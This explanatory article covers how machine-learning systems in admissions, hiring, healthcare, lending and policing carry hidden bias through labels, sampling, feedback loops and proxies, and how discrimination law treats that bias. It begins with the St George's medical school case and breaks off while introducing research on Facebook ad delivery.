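# Hidden bias in machine-learning systems and discrimination law

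## What hidden bias is and when it becomes discrimination

Employers, banks, landlords, public agencies and police forces use machine-learning systems to decide who gets an interview, a loan, a flat, a benefit or a visit from a patrol. These systems find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. A hidden bias in such a system is a systematic disadvantage to a group that nobody wrote down as a rule and that the people who use, undergo or inspect the system cannot see. Discrimination law forbids only some of these disadvantages. An early case from a London medical school contains most of the elements, although it predates modern machine learning and somebody had written the bias down as a rule.

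### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a computer program to do the first sift of applications. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that the school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so the first sift decided most applications. Franglen wanted to save work and hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff chose. He studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until, in 1979, the program's gradings agreed with the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

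The program reproduced the panel's prejudices along with its judgement. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* gives the penalty as up to 15 points for a non-European name and three points on average for being a woman.

William Evans, a junior administrator, objected within the school in 1984. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential, according to an internal memo quoted in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020). Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had meanwhile been writing to the dean to ask what the handwritten number on each applicant's form meant. In November 1986 he happened to pass an open office where Evans was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen.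 He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. With the same application marked female and non-Caucasian, it was 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties in IEEE Spectrum's account.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the enforcement body created by the Race Relations Act 1976. The Commission reported in February 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds through its program. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament four days later that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost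 an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 would have received offers. The consequences for the school were light. The Commission decided against serving a formal non-discrimination notice, and the school offered places to three people it had turned down.

### How such a system works

Franglen tuned his rules by hand. Machine learning automates the tuning, but the parts are the same, so his case is a convenient way to learn their names.

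The *training data* are the past examples a model learns from, here the application forms of earlier years and the panel's grades for them. The panel's grade is the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A *feature* is a piece of information about the applicant that is given to the model, such as an exam result, a surname or a birthplace. The *model* is the rule that predicts the label from the features. In a simple model, the rule consists of weights, which set how many points each feature counts for. The model's output for one person is a *score*, and the *cut-off* is the score at which the decision changes from interview to rejection.

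A weight harms an applicant only when it moves their score past a cut-off. Suppose that St George's interviewed everyone with a score of 30 or lower. A white man would need a score of 30 or lower on his form, but a non-white woman with an 18-point penalty would need 12 or lower before the penalty was added. The penalty would make no difference to applicants with outstanding forms, who would be interviewed anyway, or to those with very weak forms, who would be rejected anyway. It would change the outcome only for applicants in between, so a penalty on every woman and every applicant with a foreign name could deny some 60 people a year an interview without affecting many others.

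Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) point out in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that the programmer at St George's consciously put in sex and ethnicity, whereas present-day systems often find the correlations in their training data automatically. They give the example of a spam filter. Its developer starts with a million emails, 60% of which people have marked as spam, and the software works out which words, senders and spelling mistakes are associated with spam. A bank can likewise train a model on old loans and get predictions such as "a person with these characteristics has a 5% chance of not repaying". If the old decisions reflect prejudice, the software can learn that too, even if no programmer put it there.

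Colleges still train models on their own past admissions decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a selective college that no longer had standardised test scores for most of its applicants. It introduced algorithms trained on historical admissions data to help reviewers allocate their attention and avoid overlooking strong applicants, though admissions staff still make the final decisions. Other models are trained to predict a different outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) discusses one that predicts how well applicants will do at college from features such as school grades and the language of their essays. Such a model isn't trained to reproduce a panel's decisions, but the records it learns from can be distorted in other ways.

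### Three things that people call bias

Statisticians, campaigners and lawyers mean different things by "bias", and this causes many arguments about algorithms.

To a statistician, bias is error that consistently runs in one direction. A bank's model is biased in this sense if it predicts a 5% risk of default for borrowers of whom only 3% default. If it overstates everyone's risk alike, the bank loses business but the model discriminates against nobody. The program at St George's was accurate but discriminatory. It matched the gradings it had to predict at least nine times out of ten, and would have passed a purely statistical check. But the gradings were biased, so a program that reproduced them accurately was biased too. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that it "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system".

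A second meaning is an unequal outcome between groups, which is usually easy to state but hard to interpret. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, two years after the Commission's report. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get in, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. That part of the gap is an unequal outcome, but it does not by itself show that a selector treated anyone unfairly. After allowing for education and some other predictors, the study still found minority applicants 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. The researchers took this as a sign of direct discrimination, since other differences between the groups should follow origin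 rather than surname. The inference is a good one, though an unexplained gap always depends on what the researchers were able to allow for.

Whether bias is visible also depends on where one measures it. St George's looked rather good among London medical schools, since 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Candidates whom the program had marked down got the grades and entered that way, so the make-up of the student body hardly reflected the program's bias. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a wider version of this point in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025).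 He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisation around it. At St George's, one would have had to examine both the program and the school's wider admissions process.

Discrimination has a narrower meaning in law. Unlawful discrimination generally requires a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance to customers whose house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Those customers may well have thought this unfair, but a house number is not a protected characteristic, so a statute with a fixed list of such characteristics does not cover it. The pricing could still be unlawful discrimination if people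 of a particular ethnic origin lived disproportionately at addresses with a letter, because the letter would then be a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic.

### Hidden from whom

The person a system judges usually sees the least evidence of its bias. An applicant whom St George's rejected could not compare the result with that of an identical form under a different surname. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people who cannot tell why a system made a decision can hardly assess whether it discriminated against them. Online, they may not even know that a decision was made. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a 2018 complaint in which the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that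 a Facebook tool let employers target advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving at men only. The organisation's lawyer said plaintiffs were hard to find because "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

The organisation that uses a system can know almost as little, sometimes by choice. The accounts of what happened at St George's differ. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's version, an internal review noticed the weights on name and birthplace, but Franglen assured the committee that they came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. According to Younge, the school said that it had no idea race was in the program and that nobody had raised the point in any review. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff did not know what the program contained,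 and that those who did failed to report the bias. St George's had written its own software, but it is now common for one company, the *vendor*, to build a system and for another organisation, the *deployer*, to use it to make decisions about people. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the relevant choices itself, because others have already made many of the important ones.

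An auditor is anyone who checks the system for a regulator, a court, the public or the organisation. The Commission was lucky that it could point to a penalty in points. IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had put into code a prejudice that at other universities existed only in selectors' minds. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020), Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise notes that an algorithm can help to uncover discrimination that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But this helps only if the auditor has access to the system and can find something legible in it. Many algorithms are proprietary, which Katyal says shields them from scrutiny. A learned model may also contain no entry that reads "non-Caucasian", only many weights on other variables.

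An auditor in the 1980s could not have relied on counting results either, because the application form did not record race. Nobody could work out each racial group's *selection rate*, the share of a group's members who get the favourable decision. The Commission recommended adding a question about race. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minorities should have to identify themselves on the form to be protected. The national admissions bodies began monitoring home applicants by race only in 1990.

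A bias can be hidden from some of these people but obvious to others. The applicants didn't know about it, but Evans had known for years. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." When a model's weights come from training, there may be nobody who knows about the bias as Franglen did, which makes the case harder for the law.

### Two kinds of discrimination

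*Disparate treatment* is the US term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The closest European term is *direct discrimination*.

*Disparate impact* is the US term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. In Europe the nearest equivalent is *indirect discrimination*.

St George's was a case of direct discrimination because the program lowered an applicant's chances because of race itself. Franglen had wanted consistency, but that was no defence. The UK Supreme Court later stated the principle under the same Act, in a case about a Jewish school that gave priority by descent through the mother. The school had acted to comply with religious law, but the majority held, over four dissents, that the motive for applying a racial criterion was irrelevant, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Jewish Free School policy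 on admissions in breach of race relations law* (2010) reports.

*Orphanos v Queen Mary College* (1985) is a related example of indirect discrimination. The college charged lower fees to students who had lived in Britain or the European Economic Community for the three years before their course. The rule did not mention nationality, but the college conceded that a considerably smaller proportion of people from outside the Community could meet it. The House of Lords held that the college had discriminated unlawfully, but dismissed the student's claim on other grounds.

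A model that has learned its weights from old decisions does not fit neatly into either description. It resembles the residence rule because nobody gave it an instruction about race, but it also resembles Franglen's program because it may have learned the same preference that the old selectors acted on. Courts have punished the use of some biased systems and allowed others to remain in use, so one has to read both sets of rulings to see the limits of the law.

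## How biased training data makes a biased model

The builder of a model usually sets aside some of the past records as *test data* and trains the model on the rest. The builder then runs the model on the test data and counts how often its predictions match the labels. This check can show that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal a fault in the records, because the test data contain the same fault. Franglen had this problem when he checked his program against the gradings of the panel it imitated.

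Records can go wrong in several ways, and one system can suffer from more than one of them.

### Labels that record past prejudice

*Label bias* is a systematic gap between the recorded label and what the builder wants to know. An employer wants to know who would do a job well, but its files may show only whom its managers chose, and the managers may have undervalued women.

The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described it for Reuters, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms in ten years of past candidates' résumés, most of them from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that many IT applicants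 listed, and to favour verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

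Dastin's sources described what Amazon's models read, but not which outcome they had to predict. The models may have copied a preference for men at Amazon, as most people who retell the story assume. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) suggests another possible cause. If the models lacked some job-relevant information that differed on average between men and women, they could have used gendered words as a proxy for it, even with fair labels. The two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The models also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so they are a poor example of a biased model that passes its tests.

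Isley and colleagues took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then made a biased copy of the scores by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting an average of *b* points from women's. They turned the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained models to predict the biased scores from them. They did not give the models the applicants' gender as a feature.

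To measure what the models had learned, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predictions. Their mathematics gives the average gap in men's favour as

gap = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91

The first number is the gap when a model learns from the original scores. It slightly favours women, with a wide margin of error. The 0.91 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the probability, estimated from the embeddings, that the applicant is a man. If the embeddings carried no trace of gender, it would be 0 and the planted bias would have no effect on this gap. With *b* at 1, the same application scores about 1.2 points higher as a man's than as a woman's. With *b* at 2.5, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants, and the admitted class had lower original scores.

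The models' measured accuracy did not reveal the copied bias. A model that used the embeddings matched the biased scores more closely than one restricted to 396 criteria that the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff, but the restricted model matched the original scores more closely. A builder who had only the biased scores would therefore have chosen the worse model. The researchers added this bias themselves and applied it equally to all women, whereas real prejudice is probably less uniform. However, the copying did not depend on any unusual feature of the model.

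### A label that measures the wrong thing

Accurate records can still mislead if they measure something other than what the builder cares about. US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Outside researchers can usually see only such a product's output, but Obermeyer's team had its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records.

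The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

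At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software, though, forecast cost nearly equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor patients' difficulty in reaching care even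 when insured, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

Even a model that makes no mistakes can be biased, as an example with invented numbers shows. A clinic has 40 seriously ill patients, half in group A and half in group B, and 20 places on a care programme. Each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of treatment a year in group A but only $700 in group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. Each patient's bills are the same every year, so the model can predict their cost exactly from last year's bills, without knowing anyone's group.

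| Patients (invented) | Conditions each | Cost each | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in group A | 5 | $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 in group A | 4 | $4,000 | Yes | No |
| 10 in group B | 5 | $3,500 | No | Yes |
| 10 in group B | 4 | $2,800 | No | No |

The model gives all 20 places to group A. Ten people with four conditions each get in ahead of ten people with five. When the builder tests the model on other patients of the same clinic, it again predicts every bill correctly, because their bills reflect the same unequal access to care. To find the fault, somebody would have to check the model's choices against the number of conditions each patient has, instead of their bills.

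Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share rose to 21.0% when the label was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and to 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The illness model was only a little worse at predicting spending. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors' judgement had corrected less of the bias than changing the label did. Of the patients the hospital actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random within each band of scores.

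The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work found that a builder who has only the faulty label can get a better model by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer's team. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one without past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. Past costs help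 predict future costs, but they also reflect unequal access to care. In the invented clinic, a model that used only diagnoses would have given patients with five conditions the same forecast in both groups, and so would have ranked them correctly.

The same paper examines the use of arrests as a label for crime. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but the records show only who was arrested again. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. Yet living there makes another arrest more likely. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, adding the district to the model improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues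 prove a general version for models of a simple form. A builder should leave out a feature if, among people alike in the other features, it goes up with the label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. They illustrated the point with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a US county, but had to simulate the actual offending because nobody can observe it. Whether to leave out the district in a real system thus depends on an assumption about crime that nobody can check with arrest data.

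### Groups with few examples

*Sampling bias* arises when the records do not represent the people whom the system will judge. Training typically reduces the average error over all the examples, so a group with few examples has little influence on the weights, and the model may fit it badly. The test data usually have the same mix, which hides the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is correct for 99% of a majority group that makes up 90% of the test data, and for 70% of everyone else; its overall accuracy is still 96.1%.

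Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the issue famous in 2018 with *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two photograph collections that researchers then used as benchmarks, so a program could do well on either and still do badly on darker-skinned women. The companies' training data were not public, so the study showed the unequal errors more directly than their cause.

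Those programs are long out of date, and the police mostly use face recognition for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The main danger to an innocent person is a *false match*, in which the system pairs photographs of two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated more than 100 commercial systems, and a later NIST report confirmed that large differences between groups persisted (*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). According to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), these differences remained in NIST's latest results in September 2026.

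*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports how much error rates differed between demographic groups. On real faces, one system's false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median group's rate. Its rate for Black faces equalled the median, and its rate for White faces was 0.3 times the median. Women had 2.5 times the false match rate of men. Seven open systems were less uneven, but their rate for the worst-affected ethnic group was still 2.8 to 3.6 times the rate for the least affected. White faces also did best in the study's other sets of real photographs. The group that does worst seems to vary with the system and the task, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

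Such errors matter most when officers trust the match. UK police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm for searching stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead for further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of coverage in the Guardian.

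Adding more examples of a neglected group doesn't reliably make a model more accurate for that group. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from each of 12 US hospitals, then added as many as 1,000 from another hospital. A rise in an ethnic group's share of the data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. At one hospital, data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Extra records help by enlarging the sample, but they come from places where patients and outcomes differ, which can cancel the gain. A builder needs more examples of the people the system will judge, and a hospital may have already used all of those.

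### Outcomes known only for those selected

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Isley and colleagues remark that an employer typically sees job success only among the people it hired. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine which people have a label.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 570 of those borrowers repay. (These numbers are invented too.) It can report that 95% of its approvals were right, and that figure would be the same whether 30 or 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank's accounts record every default, but not which rejected applicants would have been good borrowers.

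A model trained on the 600 loans learns how people repay when the old loan officers have approved them. The direction of the bias depends on how the officers chose. If they accepted applicants from one neighbourhood only with exceptional references, those borrowers may have repaid unusually well, and the model could overestimate how well other applicants from there would repay. If the officers accepted nobody from there, the model has no data on the neighbourhood and must extrapolate from other places. If the builder makes up for the missing repayment data by labelling rejected applicants as defaulters, the officers' prejudice is built into the training labels.

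Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a credit model might maximise overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its data reflect *redlining*, the old practice of withholding credit from neighbourhoods where minorities lived. The lender's own results would not reveal the mistake. To detect it, the lender would have to lend to some applicants the model rejects, or find out how they fared with other lenders. St George's got such evidence by accident, from the students it admitted through clearing.

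### Forecasts that shape the next records

Arrest records depend partly on where the police look. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that compared police records with an independent measure of behaviour. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and observation to estimate who delivered drugs. They found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they accounted for how much people sped.

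A *feedback loop* starts when a department uses a forecast built on such records to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts, north and south, have the same number of drug offences, and each patrol records five offences a month. For historical reasons the police send six patrols north and four south, so they record 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on these records forecasts 30 and 20 for the next month. If the department divides its patrols in the same proportion, it again records 30 and 20. The forecast matches the new records exactly, and the police will keep treating the north as the more criminal district for as long as they follow it.

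If the department instead sends eight patrols to the district with the higher forecast, it records 40 offences in the north and 10 in the south. A small chance difference in the past records has grown to four to one, and the commander can cite the 40 offences as proof that the forecast was right. How fast a bias grows therefore depends on how the department acts on the forecast as well as on the model.

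The example assumes that the police find every offence themselves. That is roughly true of drug dealing, but burglary victims usually call the police regardless of where the patrols are, so the loop should affect burglary records less. Lenders and employers can also create loops if they retrain a model on the people its previous version selected.

### Scores built on other scores

The output of one model often becomes a feature in another, which can carry bias from the first into the second. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), which analyses 15 US civil enforcement actions, calls this *cascading algorithmic bias*. Its main example is the credit score. Redlining and other past discrimination damaged people's credit histories, which lowers their scores today. Insurers, landlords and employers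 then use those scores for decisions unrelated to lending.

A tenant-screening company, for instance, may use credit history in a model that predicts which applicants will cause problems for a landlord. If people with low credit scores have missed rent more often, the model learns to rate them lower, and the builder finds that including the credit score makes the model more accurate. But the score may be a poor guide to some tenants, such as those with a housing voucher that guarantees the landlord monthly rent, as renters argued in their case against the screening company SafeRent.

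Each company in such a chain can test its own product and find nothing wrong. The credit bureau checks that its score predicts repayment, and the screening company checks that its score predicts what landlords care about. Neither has a reason to check what happens to a person scored by both. Someone with an unfairly low credit score may be refused a loan, a flat and a job because of it, and the three refusals will look like independent judgements.

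An investigator who finds a disparity at the end of a chain of systems has to trace it back through every system that contributed, and Chien and colleagues write that enforcement agencies lack tools to measure how the effects compound. Credit scores are a known source of the problem, but companies increasingly sell other businesses scores of their own design, often with little transparency or validation. A buyer may not know which older scores went into them.

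## How a model uses traits it was never given

The hospital software that Obermeyer's team studied did not take race as an input, and Isley and colleagues withheld gender from their admissions models, but the results still disadvantaged one group in each case. Leaving out the race or sex column is the simplest precaution, and researchers call it *blindness* or *fairness through unawareness*. Few of them favour it, according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), because machine learning can effectively recreate the missing column from the others.

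### A lender that knows only the zone

In this invented example, a lender has records of two equally large and equally qualified groups of past applicants, A and B. Its loan officers approved 40% of group A and 60% of group B, regardless of where in town they lived. Nine in ten members of group A live in zone 1, and nine in ten members of group B live in zone 2. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict approval from the zone alone.

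In zone 1, 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, so the past approval rate there is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%. In zone 2 it is 58%. Given only the zone, the model predicts these two rates. Nine tenths of group A get a prediction of 42% and one tenth get 58%, which averages 43.6%. Group B averages 56.4%. The gap between the groups' approval rates was 20 points under the officers, and 12.8 points of it remain in the model's predictions without the group column.

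The gap shrinks because each zone contains a few members of the other group. If a share *p* of each group lives in its own zone,

surviving gap = (2*p* − 1)² × original gap

The gap disappears when *p* is 0.5, because the zone then carries no information about the group. When *p* is 1, the zone identifies each applicant's group exactly. Adding the applicants' qualifications to the model would not remove the gap. The groups are equally qualified, so qualifications cannot explain why zone 1 had fewer approvals.

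A cut-off can make the disparity much worse. If the lender approves everyone whose prediction is above 50%, it approves all of zone 2 and nobody in zone 1. It therefore approves 10% of group A and 90% of group B, a gap of 80 percentage points. Members of group B who live in zone 1 are also refused loans, although the officers had favoured their group.

The zone misplaces one person in ten, and further proxies correct some of those mistakes. Suppose the lender adds the applicant's old school, and the schools are divided in much the same way as the zones. Someone from zone 1 who went to a school with mostly group A pupils almost certainly belongs to group A, so the model can now predict close to 40% for them. Applicants whose zone suggests one group and whose school suggests the other get a prediction near 50%. Each new proxy leaves fewer people with predictions near 50%, and the two groups'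 averages move back towards 40% and 60%. The builder has a reason to add such features, because each one makes the model better at predicting the old decisions. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) states the general rule that if the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

### Many weak features

A proxy can be much less obvious than a zone when it combines many features that are each only weakly related to group membership. For example, if 60% of group A and 40% of group B own a particular brand of phone, guessing a person's group from their phone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such yes-or-no features, independent of one another within each group, guessing the group that most of them point to would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more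 slowly as features are added.

Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding* because the data contain the same information about the group many times over. Deleting one of the 101 features leaves 100 that together predict the group about as well. An inspector who examined the model would find 101 small weights, but no penalty like the one at St George's. The model needs no separate step to infer anyone's group. Training gave each feature a small weight because that improved the match with past decisions, and the bias appears only when the model adds up the weighted features.

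Weights of this kind can also hide a bias by cancelling out. Ferrara describes a model that favours one group over another through one feature and penalises it through a second, so the groups' total scores look equal even though the model treats them differently. To detect this, Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their scores. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

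Vital signs are a real example of weak features. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues matched 844 Black intensive care patients with 844 White ones by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Typical heart rates were 87 and 84 beats a minute, and typical oxygen readings were 99% and 98%, differences almost useless for guessing any one patient's race. Yet a model trained to predict race from four vital signs reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74. This is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a sensor whose readings vary with skin colour, but a model using only heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure still reached about 0.64.

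### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Radiologists generally believe they cannot do this from an x-ray. On chest x-rays from three collections, covering more than 200,000 patients, the models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models stayed accurate on x-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

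The researchers then looked for the cue but did not find it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. Diagnoses reached 0.61 at most, breast density combined with age reached 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, but when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the x-rays, where bone appears, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Training on images with the same mix of diseases in every group lowered it to 0.75, still well above chance.

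Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the information about race to any one part of the x-ray. In most cases a model trained on one ninth of the image did almost as well as one trained on the whole, and blanking out any single ninth made little difference. When the team filtered the images until only fine texture remained, its radiologists could not tell that they were looking at an x-ray, but the models still predicted race well. The researchers concluded that it might be impossible to make such a model "colorblind".

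Later work helps explain the result. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the shades of grey carry the signal. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, a simple count of how many pixels have each shade, with all anatomy removed, is enough to predict race. They add that technical settings, such as the angle of the x-ray, contribute a great deal. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) traced the signal in heart scans mostly to areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

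Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed how a model can appear to detect race by detecting something else. Their models predicted race from heart ultrasound rather poorly. With equal shares of men and women in both racial groups, the AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.57. The researchers then increased the share of men among the White patients in the training data and the share of women among the others, and the AUC rose towards 0.84, the AUC for telling men from women. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes the prediction of race from chest x-rays largely to non-biological differences between the groups' images. This is a good reason not to treat these results as evidence of biological differences, but it doesn't protect patients, because a model can use a camera angle as a proxy for race just as easily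 as a physical trait.

It is less clear whether models trained to diagnose disease use race. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the Gichoya study, the researchers trained a model only to detect disease, then froze most of it and trained a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The model therefore contained information about race, but its diagnoses may not have depended on it. Sutariya and Petersen cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a network trained on ordinary photographs. That network cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis. Glocker's group also found that racial gaps in diagnosis tended to disappear after they adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

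Some evidence suggests that models use demographic traits when making diagnoses. Inside Precision Medicine reports on a study in which the models that best predicted demographic traits were also the least accurate at diagnosing some groups. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) used deliberately unbalanced sets of brain scans and found that both race and sex can distort a model's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models able to detect race "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they did not test that claim. Models' ability to detect race is well established, but each product has to be checked to see whether it relies on that ability.

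### Advertisements aimed at everyone

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then selects which members of that audience see the ad. For each free ad space, the software runs an auction that combines the advertiser's bid with predictions of how users will respond to the ad and how relevant they will find it. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on their own ads to measure the effect of the software's selection.

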